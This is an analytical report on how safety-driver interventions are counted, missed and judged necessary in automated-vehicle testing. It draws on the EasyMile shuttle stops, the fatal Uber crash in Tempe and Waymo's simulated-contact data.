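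Manufacturers allowed their vehicles to operate in some of this weather. Hong and colleagues report that EasyMile's user guide for the Fairfax model permitted operation in heavy rain and in up to medium-high snowfall, but warned that either might slow or stop the vehicle. Roadside plants are another likely cause. The Fairfax researchers could not explain many of the events they reviewed, and they suggest changes in the shape or density of foliage, sensor malfunctions and system defects as possible reasons. They advise planners to trim vegetation along shuttle routes.

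Other road users trigger stops too. In Fairfax, the most common identifiable reasons the shuttle or its operator stopped were oncoming traffic, parked vehicles and pedestrians. On roads with a shared turning lane in the middle, drivers passed the slow shuttle and cut in front of it, which caused E-stops. In Norway, the Institute of Transport Economics (TØI, 2021) found that many cyclists overtook the shuttles because they were so slow. This led to frequent stops, though the institute rarely saw aggressive behaviour towards the shuttles.

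The Fairfax researchers classified each E-stop as valid or invalid. *Evaluation Tool Kit for Automated Shuttle Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong and Klauer, 2022) defines a valid E-stop as one the vehicle makes because of another road user or a potential conflict. An invalid one results from sensor error, over-sensitivity to something like blowing leaves, rubbish or a chunk of snow, or an unknown cause.

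These labels are useful for finding false alarms, but they don't show which stops were necessary. A stop counts as valid if an obstacle or threat was visible, even if gentler braking would have been enough to avoid it. A stop labelled invalid may still have had a good cause that the cameras could not record, such as a steering fault.

### The EasyMile stop in Columbus

A stop of this kind injured a passenger in Columbus, Ohio, eight months before the Fairfax study began. The city had launched two EasyMile shuttles in the residential neighbourhood of Linden in February 2020. On 20 February, one was carrying two passengers at 7.1 mph when it stopped suddenly. One passenger slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), by the city's transport technology programme, Smart Columbus, describes 115 tests and exercises before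 the launch.

The shuttle made this stop by itself. Its software continuously checked a set of rules that EasyMile calls the safety chain, and braked whenever conditions did not meet them. According to Smart Columbus (2020), a slight deviation in the steering triggered the stop. In its fuller account, the programme compares this to a steering wheel slipping in a driver's hands. It adds that insects or another vehicle's exhaust can also cause sudden stops, and that how weight is distributed in the shuttle can affect whether it meets the rules.

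Smart Columbus suspended both shuttles. On 25 February, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, announced that it had suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the vehicles could stay on the road without passengers while NHTSA examined the technology and how it was operated. EasyMile said the shuttle had stopped "as it is programmed to do for safety". Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that in May, after the review, the company still called the stop "the safest response" and pointed out that trams and subways brake more abruptly.

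EasyMile may have been right that stopping was the correct response to a steering fault, but the regulator's conditions for resuming passenger service mostly concerned the effect of a sudden stop on the people inside. EasyMile's plan, developed while working with NHTSA, required seat belts, warning signs and an audio message that the vehicle could stop suddenly. It also included more operator training, monitoring of operators' performance and an alternative hand-held controller. Mass Transit's *Slight deviation in steering caused February sudden stop incident of Linden LEAP* (2020) reported that EasyMile was cleared in mid-May to restart its U.S. operations, though each site still had to make the changes before carrying passengers.

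EasyMile also adjusted the safety-chain rules to reduce sudden stops, within established safety limits. Seat belts make the remaining hard stops less harmful. In Columbus, operators received extra training in anticipating and preventing sudden stops. This training probably increases the number of interventions, because an operator who expects a sudden stop will often slow the shuttle first. A project that trains its operators this way may therefore report more interventions even though its safety has improved.

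### What a needless stop costs

A needless hard stop can harm passengers even at walking or jogging pace, as the Columbus fall shows. If needless stops did no harm, both people and vehicles should stop at the slightest doubt. Many people who defend cautious testing assume something like this, and they are nearly right about gentle stops on an empty street.

The risk of a fall belongs in the calculation. If a stop has a chance *r* of causing a fall that costs *F*, the threshold rises from *c*/*L* to

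(*c* + *rF*)/*L*.

Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as bad as the delay from a stop, and a fall is 100 times as bad. If one hard stop in 1,000 causes a fall, the crash risk that justifies stopping rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. If passengers are standing and one stop in 20 causes a fall, it rises to 0.6%. These figures are invented, but they show why the right amount of caution depends on who is aboard and how hard the vehicle brakes. At the original threshold of 0.1%, there are 999 needless stops for every crash prevented, so even a one-in-1,000 risk of a fall would mean about one fall per prevented crash.

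Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if the gap is at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that distance is about 17 metres at 25 mph. A following driver who sees no reason for the vehicle ahead to stop may react later than usual.

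There is little direct evidence on this point from shuttles. Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, studied traffic around a shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota, and found more overtaking near it, including at crossings where the shuttle could hide a pedestrian from the passing driver. They warn that this may lead to more pedestrian crashes, sideswipes and rear-end collisions. They identify the shuttle's exceptionally low speed, the queues behind it and poor communication with other road users as causes, but do not single out sudden stops.

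In the Fairfax data, the shuttle also seems to have delayed traffic mainly by driving slowly, and only slightly by stopping. It averaged 6 to 8 mph, which Hong and colleagues link to congestion and to illegal or risky overtaking. When they removed the stops and takeovers from the calculation, the average speed did not change significantly. A stop can still give the drivers behind another reason to overtake, and if one of them cuts in too closely, the shuttle brakes again.

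## When does a safety driver fail to step in?

Missed interventions aren't counted, so the intervention rate can be low even when supervision is poor. Drivers fail to step in because they aren't watching, don't expect the car to fail, or have too little time to act once they realise it has.

### Watching a car that rarely fails

Psychologists have studied long monitoring tasks since the 1940s, when Mackworth began his research on radar operators. Their findings, summarised in *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partially automated driving, show that people become worse at detecting an infrequent signal the longer they watch for it. This is called the **vigilance decrement**. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off. The decline is more likely when signals are rare and the task demands little, and both are true of supervising a test car that drives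 well.

Results from driving experiments are less uniform. *Mind the road* measured response times on a hazard-detection task in a simulator. Responses slowed slightly over time under partial automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving, but neither time nor driving mode had a significant effect by itself. Earlier experiments by Greenlee and colleagues found clearer declines under automation. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, which used recordings of brain responses, points to a loss of attention even over short periods. Trained safety drivers may do better than the participants in such experiments, but they also have to keep watching for a whole shift.

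Whether a safety driver steps in depends on what she expects as well as how much time she has. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews research on **automation complacency**, which means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A driver whose car has stopped for the last 500 pedestrians has good reason to expect it to stop for the next one, so she tends to supervise the system less well as it improves.

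### How much time a takeover needs

Even an attentive driver needs time to notice a hazard, decide to act and move her foot, and the vehicle then needs time to respond. The times below are invented but plausible for a car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second).

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the hazard | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| Deciding to take over | 0.5 s | 10 m |
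| Moving the foot to the brake | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Brakes building up force | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² | 2.9 s | 29 m |
| **Total** | **4.9 s** | **69 m** |

If the hazard comes into view 70 metres away, the car stops a metre short of it. If the driver takes one second longer to notice the hazard, the car hits it at about 37 mph.

A safety driver also has to notice that the car isn't responding. Suppose the car normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s². From 45 mph, it would start braking 67 metres before the point where it needs to stop. If the driver trusts the car enough to wait for it to brake, she will have 67 metres left when she notices that it hasn't, and she needs 69 to stop. To be sure of stopping in time, she has to act before the car would normally start braking, so many of her interventions will be unnecessary.

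### The crash in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had been in automated mode for about 19 minutes. NTSB investigators reconstructed what the car's automated system did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
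|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected her; the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object; the system predicted it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path was stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
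| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The driver turned the wheel, which ended automated mode |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. The software also did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

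Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. If the permitted braking still could not prevent a crash, the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact.

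Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The design therefore relied on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the section of road where the crash later happened. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, looked up about one second before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after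 it.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 *g*, enough to stop from 44.8 mph in about 22 metres. That left 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, in which to start braking. The Board gives a more cautious 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the time needed to stop from the time to impact. This understates the time available, since a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Allowing for earlier detection too, the Board concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

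About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned the same driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but because the system failed to recognise Herzberg, it gave none until it was too late. A simple count of takeovers would also include her steering movement 0.02 seconds before impact, even though it came too late to help.

The Board describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had put the phone in place before setting off, so her attention didn't simply fade. But someone who expected the car to fail every few minutes would be much less likely to watch television while supervising it.

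### How Uber supervised its drivers

The driver had completed at least three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises with motorised dummies, some of which simulated pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Company policy prohibited using a phone at the wheel.

A camera in each car recorded the driver, so Uber could have checked whether the Tempe driver was following its phone policy. Supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. From April 2017 to February 2018, these reviews identified 18 drivers who had broken the policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe driver before the crash.

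Until autumn 2017, a second Uber employee sat beside the driver and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified this task and made it the driver's job. The company could now run more vehicles, but the driver occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice a hazard or object to her using her phone. According to Fortune (2019), other developers, such as Cruise, used two people per vehicle.

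The Board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. The Board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

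Its recommendations went beyond the driver:

- NHTSA should require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and should evaluate them, including how developers monitor drivers' attention.
- Arizona should require applications that include a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and have experts review them before it grants a permit.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
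- Uber should finish setting up a formal safety management system.

### The driver and the car as one safety system

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a test programme has to assess the driver and the software together. Developers expect prototype software to fail, so public safety depends on whether the driver can cope with the failures that occur. Koopman and Osyk warn that coping with failures becomes harder as the software matures.

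The following invented figures, per 10,000 miles, show why this matters.

| Dangers the system would not resolve | Share the driver catches | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.03 |

Between the first two rows, the software causes a tenth as many dangers, but the number the driver misses doubles because the share she misses rises from 1% to 20%. Further improvement makes testing safer even though she misses a growing share, because there are far fewer dangers to catch. Testing is most dangerous in the middle, when failures are too rare to keep her alert but still common enough to hurt people.

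It is uncertain how much drivers' attention declines as the software improves, and Koopman's illustrations of the relationship are hypothetical. If attention declined only slightly, every improvement in the software would make testing safer. The kind of failure matters too, since a driver may cope well when the car warns her several seconds before the software disengages, but badly when it misjudges a pedestrian without warning.

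If this argument is right, a company should supervise its drivers more strictly as its software moves from immature to moderately good, even if the car seems to be doing well. Uber instead removed the second employee from its test cars about five months before the crash.

### Rewards for few interventions

A company can also make its drivers less willing to act. In the earlier calculation, stepping in was worthwhile when the chance of a crash exceeded *c*/*L*, the cost of a needless stop divided by the cost of a crash. If each takeover also costs the driver a bonus or a reprimand worth *b*, her threshold rises to

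(*c* + *b*)/*L*.

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop and *b* is nine times *c*, the crash risk at which the safety driver steps in rises from 0.1% to 1%. She then lets the car continue whenever the risk is between 0.1% and 1%, and some of those situations end in crashes.

She will then learn from experience to keep waiting. When the chance of a crash is 0.5%, waiting turns out well 199 times out of 200, and each time she keeps the bonus. Her supervisors see fewer interventions and no crashes, so they may conclude that the reward is working.

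Reporting requirements can also discourage takeovers. Uber told its drivers to mark each takeover on the tablet within ten seconds if possible, and to report it to a supervisor after pulling over or completing the route. Companies need this information, but drivers may hesitate to take over if doing so always leads to an awkward conversation.

The driver in the Tempe crash had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber said the criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and the Board does not attribute the crash to a reward for few interventions. A company could reward good supervision by basing awards on whether drivers watch the road, regardless of how often they take over.

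### Can companies keep drivers attentive?

Supporters of road testing accept that supervision is imperfect. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* acknowledges that testing puts the public at risk, discusses how much risk is tolerable, and compares it with letting teenagers learn to drive beside an adult. The comparison is reasonable for an early prototype but weaker for a more mature test car, because a learner's frequent mistakes help keep the adult alert, while a mature car gives its supervisor little to do.

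The industry's main guidance is SAE J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (SAE International, 2020). It covers test drivers inside Level 3 to 5 prototypes, but not remote supervisors. The current edition incorporates the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) best practice on test drivers and upgrades the document from an information report to a recommended practice. The evidence for J3018's main measures varies.

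**Training.** Under the AVSC guidance, drivers progress from the classroom to a closed course, where instructors expose them to faults that require a takeover, and then to supervised driving on public roads. They must pass written and practical tests along the way. SAE International adds that novices should work with experienced testers. This practice should help drivers decide and act faster, but it helps much less when they aren't watching the road. The Tempe driver had trained for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the Board ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash.

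**Shift limits.** AVSC suggests a baseline of a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for road difficulty and system maturity. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test drivers and refers to the rules for pilots, truck drivers and train crews. Breaks should reduce fatigue, but if most of the decline in vigilance occurs within the first 15 minutes, a break after two hours comes too late to prevent it. The Tempe driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence that she was tired.

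In the three minutes before the Tempe crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Uber later installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Such a system would probably have detected the driver's inattention in Tempe. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) recommends cameras or other sensors that warn inattentive drivers immediately, or at least regular reviews of the recordings. However, gaze monitoring can miss a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) proposes a score that combines data from the driver and the vehicle, which might detect some of these lapses.

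AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early testing. The Board reasoned that a second person can spot hazards and remind the driver of her responsibilities, but it inferred this from one crash, not a trial. If each person independently misses 20% of dangers, together they miss only 4%. In practice, they will often relax at the same time because they trust the same car, so they will miss more than that. Koopman's argument also suggests that a second person may be more valuable later, when failures are rarer, than in early testing. AVSC says that monitoring the driver may also become more important as the technology matures.

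Uber adopted all four measures when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gives the driver more time to react. The Board said the second person and the real-time monitoring begin to address the weaknesses in oversight. That modest assessment was appropriate because the Board had no data on how many more dangers the new arrangement caught.

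### How to measure missed interventions

J3018 doesn't address the collection of data on drivers' performance, so companies have to choose their own measures.

The simplest way to check whether safety drivers are watching the road is to review video from randomly chosen parts of ordinary shifts. The selection should be random because reviewing only reported violations, as Uber mostly did, misses drivers whom nobody reports. Video shows how often drivers look away and for how long, but not whether they would have intervened in time.

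Planted test events measure failures to step in more directly. The simulator study in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) included a silent failure in every automated trial. The car headed towards a collision with a motorcycle, and the participant had to intervene. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so participants could not learn where to expect it. A company could run similar tests with its safety drivers in a simulator or on a closed course. AVSC says companies should never inject faults on public roads.

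If drivers catch all of *n* representative planted dangers, the company can be about 95% confident that *s*, the share of such dangers they catch, is at least 1 − 3/*n*. It would need about 60 successes in a row to show that *s* is at least 95%, and about 300 to show that it is at least 99%. Frequent failures keep people alert, so a test with a failure in every trial will probably overestimate how well drivers supervise a car that fails once a month. Spacing the failures out makes the test more realistic but much slower.

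A company can also search its driving logs for near misses in which nobody intervened, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian. If it counts such a pass as a harmful outcome and finds that drivers prevented 18 and missed two, it can estimate *s* as 18/20, or 90%. Collections of takeovers, such as the ADAS-TO recordings from 2026, don't include the missed cases.

The search will miss dangers that the car's sensors or software failed to recognise, which are often the ones that matter most. An independent warning system can help find them. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, 1.3 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. A company could record such warnings and check what the driver was doing at the time.

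Crashes under supervision are the clearest evidence of missed interventions, but they are rare and many reveal little about the driver. Uber's records from September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, and in two, a pedestrian vandalised it. In another, the safety driver hit a parked car after taking over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Only the remaining case, in which the test car struck a bent bollard partly in its lane, looks like a possible missed intervention.

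## How can one tell which interventions were necessary?

The log of a takeover shows what happened after the driver acted. Whether she needed to act depends on what would have happened if she hadn't, which nobody can record but an analyst can estimate by simulation. Sorting takeovers by how dangerous they looked takes less work, but how dangerous a takeover looked may not show whether it was necessary.

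### Replaying an event without the driver

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the steps in Waymo's counterfactual simulations:

1. Cut the log at the moment the driver took over. Everything before the cut really happened.
2. Start the driving software from the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration, feed it the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds.
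3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with the output of a behaviour model, which predicts how a person would have braked or swerved in response to the simulated car.
5. Check for overlap again. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

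Waymo ran each replay on the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would have made the software look better than it was during the drive, because engineers had already learned from those takeovers. Rerunning old events on new software is a good test of whether a fix works, but it can't show whether the original intervention was necessary.

The sensor data in step 2 are a source of error because the car recorded them along the path the human drove, and the simulated car soon leaves that path. If the simulated car is a few metres further on, a pedestrian behind a parked van might come into view earlier or later than in the recording. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about training, reduces this problem by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. Its simulator then renders new camera images and laser scans from wherever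 the simulated car goes.

Even a complete record does not guarantee an exact replay. *BranchDrive* (2026) compares alternative actions in CARLA, a driving simulator, by rerunning the same route with the same settings and random seed, but this does not restore the simulator's full internal state when the alternatives begin. A log from a real street contains much less information than the simulator provides.

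### What other road users would have done

The largest errors come from predicting what other people would do. The simplest replay keeps everyone else on their recorded path. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) treats this as reasonable for only about a second after the car's action changes, because other drivers need roughly that long to notice and react.

Schwall and colleagues give an example of how a replay can go wrong later on. A car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the replay, the software keeps braking, while the vehicle behind continues at its recorded speed and hits the test car. In reality, the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

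Much depends on that driver. In a hypothetical case, both vehicles are travelling at 25 mph, 15 metres apart, and the software brakes to a stop at 3 m/s².

| Assumed behaviour of the following driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded speed | Contact at about 21 mph |
| Reacts after 1.0 s, brakes at 3 m/s² | Stops 3.8 m behind |
| Reacts after 1.5 s, brakes at 3 m/s² | Contact at about 7 mph |
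| Reacts after 1.5 s, brakes at 5 m/s² | Stops 6.6 m behind |

A half-second difference in this driver's assumed reaction time determines whether the replay ends in a collision, and the log contains no evidence of how the driver would have reacted.

Keeping other road users on their recorded paths can also hide a collision. If the safety driver swerves and an oncoming motorist brakes in response, the replay includes that braking, even though the motorist might have had no reason to brake if the software had kept driving. If the braking prevents an overlap in step 3, the analyst never reaches the behaviour model in step 4.

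*DRARL* (2025), which uses disengagements to train driving software, warns that software trained against fixed recordings can adapt too closely to particular paths and may become more dangerous. The usual alternative is to let the simulated road users react. The intelligent driver model, for example, sets a following vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. Another standard model, MOBIL, determines when a simulated driver changes lanes, based partly on how much the change would force others to brake.

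Waymo built its own models of how people react and calibrated them on data from real collisions and near-collisions. The simulated person reacts when events differ from what they expected, and brakes and steers within human limits. Waymo has separate models for pedestrians, cyclists and heavy trucks.

For the published results, each model produced a single response to a given situation. Using a single response is easy to explain but can distort the count. Suppose a developer replays 1,000 takeovers, and in each there is a 2% chance that the other driver would have reacted too slowly to avoid contact. Without the takeovers, about 20 contacts would have followed. Simulating a typical reaction every time would produce none, while simulating an unusually slow one may produce far too many.

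Schwall and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions and suggest that assigning a probability to each outcome could be an improvement. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in December 2016, already had a simulator that could help with this. It could create thousands of variations on one event by changing the timing, speed and angle of the vehicles and people involved (Waymo, 2016). The share of variations that end in contact is a usable probability only if each variation is about as common in the simulator as it would be on the road.

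### What counts as harm

The share of necessary interventions also depends on which outcomes the analyst counts as harmful. Suppose an analyst replays 100 takeovers. In 4 the car hits something, in 11 it narrowly misses, and in 9 it runs a red light or crosses a solid line with nobody near. The other 76 end without incident. The necessary share is 4% if only contact counts, 15% if near misses also count, and 24% if traffic violations count as well.

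Near misses need a numerical boundary. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classifies each simulation by its lowest time to collision. Zero is a crash, and anything above zero up to half a second is a near-crash. Raising that boundary to one second would reclassify some takeovers from precautionary to necessary without any change in the driving.

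Some analysts combine several measures into one score, such as the closest distance to another road user and how abruptly the car accelerated or turned. The result then depends on the weight given to each measure. *BranchDrive* acknowledges that its weights reflect particular trade-offs and are not a universal definition of safe driving.

The easiest definition to defend counts a takeover as necessary only if it prevented contact, because people can agree on whether two objects touched, but it is too narrow for some purposes. In the Motional road tests described earlier, at least 4 of TreeIRL's 15 safety takeovers prevented traffic-light violations. If the cross street was empty each time, those takeovers would count as unnecessary under this definition, even though a car that runs red lights is not ready for release.

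### Google's 13 simulated contacts

Google replayed the 69 safety-related takeovers from its first report to California, which ran to November 2015, and found 13 contacts in the replays. The blog post *Google releases detailed intervention rates* quotes Chris Urmson, who headed engineering on the project, as saying that two of the 13 involved traffic cones and that another driver's recklessness caused three.

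Excluding the cones lowers the necessary share from 19% to 16%, and also excluding the three cases of reckless driving lowers it to 12%. There is a reasonable argument for excluding the cones, but the reckless-driving cases should stay in. A car without a safety driver will also encounter reckless drivers, and the intervention was just as necessary whoever caused the danger.

Urmson was encouraged by the timing. Eight of the 13 contacts occurred in about 53,000 miles in 2014, or one every 6,600 miles. The other five occurred in the remaining 371,000 or so miles, or one every 74,000. Five events are too few for a precise rate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 32,000 and 230,000 miles per contact. Even 32,000 would be a large improvement on 6,600. This is much better evidence of progress than a falling disengagement rate, because the simulation removes most of the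 precautionary takeovers. But the simulation covers only dangers the safety drivers caught, and the roads may have changed between the two periods.

All 69 disengagements happened on the road. In the 13 most serious, Google simulated only what would have followed if the driver had not taken over. Autocar Professional mistakenly reported that these 13 disengagements were themselves simulated and that only the other 56 were real-life situations. An article on Consumer Watchdog's website wrongly attributed the 13 simulated contacts to a different group, the 272 occasions when the software had detected a problem and handed over control.

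Waymo's report for the following year describes the same replay method, but its main text doesn't give the number of simulated contacts. It states that disengagements for safe operation fell from 0.16 to 0.13 per thousand miles. Without the number of simulated contacts, a reader can't tell whether the cars encountered fewer dangers or the drivers made fewer precautionary takeovers.

### Waymo's 47 contacts

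Waymo published much more in 2020. Schwall and colleagues covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020. They listed every actual contact, however slight, and every contact that the simulation predicted after a disengagement.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
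| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

The cars actually touched something 20 times. In two of those cases, the simulation indicated that the collision would have been worse if the driver had not taken over, so the table lists them under their simulated outcomes. Drivers prevented the other 27 simulated contacts by taking over.

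Publishing both kinds of contact lets readers estimate quantities that can't be seen in an intervention rate. A safety driver was in the car for 46 of the 47 contacts, some of which the driver prevented and some of which occurred. If contact is the harm that counts and the simulations are right, Waymo's software met an unresolved danger about once every 133,000 miles (6.1 million ÷ 46), which is *h* in the earlier model. The drivers prevented 27 of the 46 contacts, so *s*, the share they caught, was about 59%.

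The type of collision, rather than poor supervision, explains most of that. In all but one of the rear-end cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, often while it was waiting at a light or for a gap in traffic, and a safety driver can do little to prevent this. When vehicles crossed or turned into each other's paths, the safety drivers prevented or softened 14 of 15 collisions. An average of *s* over all dangers therefore hides large differences between types of danger.

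The simulated contacts also tended to be more serious. Of the 17 contacts with at least a 10% chance of injuring someone, 13 were simulated, so a safety record based only on actual outcomes would have left them out. None of the 47 contacts reached Waymo's higher severity classes, but Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw meaningful conclusions about how often such crashes occur.

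Deciding whether an intervention was necessary still takes judgement, as individual cases show. In the simulated head-on collision, a vehicle was driving the wrong way at night. The Waymo car braked to a stop in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The analysts assumed that the other driver was severely impaired or tired and would not have swerved. This is plausible, but an alert driver could have avoided the collision, and the intervention would then count as precautionary. In another case, a driver cut in and braked hard, and the simulated Waymo car touched the vehicle at a relative speed of 1 mph. Braking slightly earlier would have avoided contact.

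More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no simulated contact. This figure isn't directly comparable with Google's 19% because the two percentages use different totals. Google's total was the 69 takeovers it had classified as safety-related, while Waymo's 2020 total included every time automated mode ended for any reason, and many of those were routine. If 27 contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's announced California rate of one per 11,017 miles used the state's much narrower legal definition. Readers can't interpret the share of interventions that were necessary without knowing which interventions were counted.

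The large total also makes the single-response models more important. If each disengagement that ended harmlessly in simulation had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of contact, they would have produced at least 27 more contacts, doubling the number prevented. Most routine disengagements surely carried far less risk, but nobody can check this from the published results.

Other developers use different measures. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, reported in figures from around October 2024 that over 80% of commercial loads on its planned Dallas to Houston route needed no on-site support. It never expected to reach 100%, because someone has to replace burst tyres. The figure is useful for planning a freight service, but readers can't tell from it how many interventions prevented a crash.

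### Sorting takeovers without a simulator

Simulation needs the original driving software, detailed logs and models of other road users. Outside researchers rarely have all three. They can instead look for signs of danger in the recorded event, as Wang and Zhou do in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*.

The ADAS-TO dataset contains 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers using Level 2 assistance. The recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and from the researchers' own project in Tampa, Florida. The drivers were customers and other ordinary users rather than trained test staff. Their habits may differ from those of a safety driver whose job is to supervise the software, so the percentages should not be applied directly to test programmes.

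The reviewers first removed takeovers that had nothing to do with a problem. Drivers often switch off assistance to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and these planned manoeuvres accounted for 60% of the clips. After the reviewers also excluded unclear cases, 6,206 takeovers remained in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle.

Separately, the researchers screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 m/s (about 7 mph) for signs of severity. Any one of nine indicators was enough to select an event. Five of them were:

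| Indicator | Threshold | Takeovers with usable data | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest time to collision | Under 2 s | 3,662 | 142 |
| Hardest braking | Over 5 m/s² | 5,781 | 85 |
| Time until crossing a lane line | Under 1 s | 3,820 | 151 |
| Distance from lane centre | Over 0.85 m | 4,014 | 253 |
| Speed of steering-wheel movement | Top 2% | 5,781 | 116 |

The reviewers examined 749 events, or 13% of those screened. In 43% of the reviewed events the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had cut in. Thresholds such as "top 2%" help find events to review, but they can't be used to measure whether a fleet has improved, because they select the same share of events from a safe fleet as from a dangerous one.

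In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver started to act before the log recorded that assistance was off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and some of this may reflect how quickly each car processes its signals. Still, cutting the log at the recorded disengagement may leave part of the driver's response in the simulation, so analysts should cut it at the first driver input instead.

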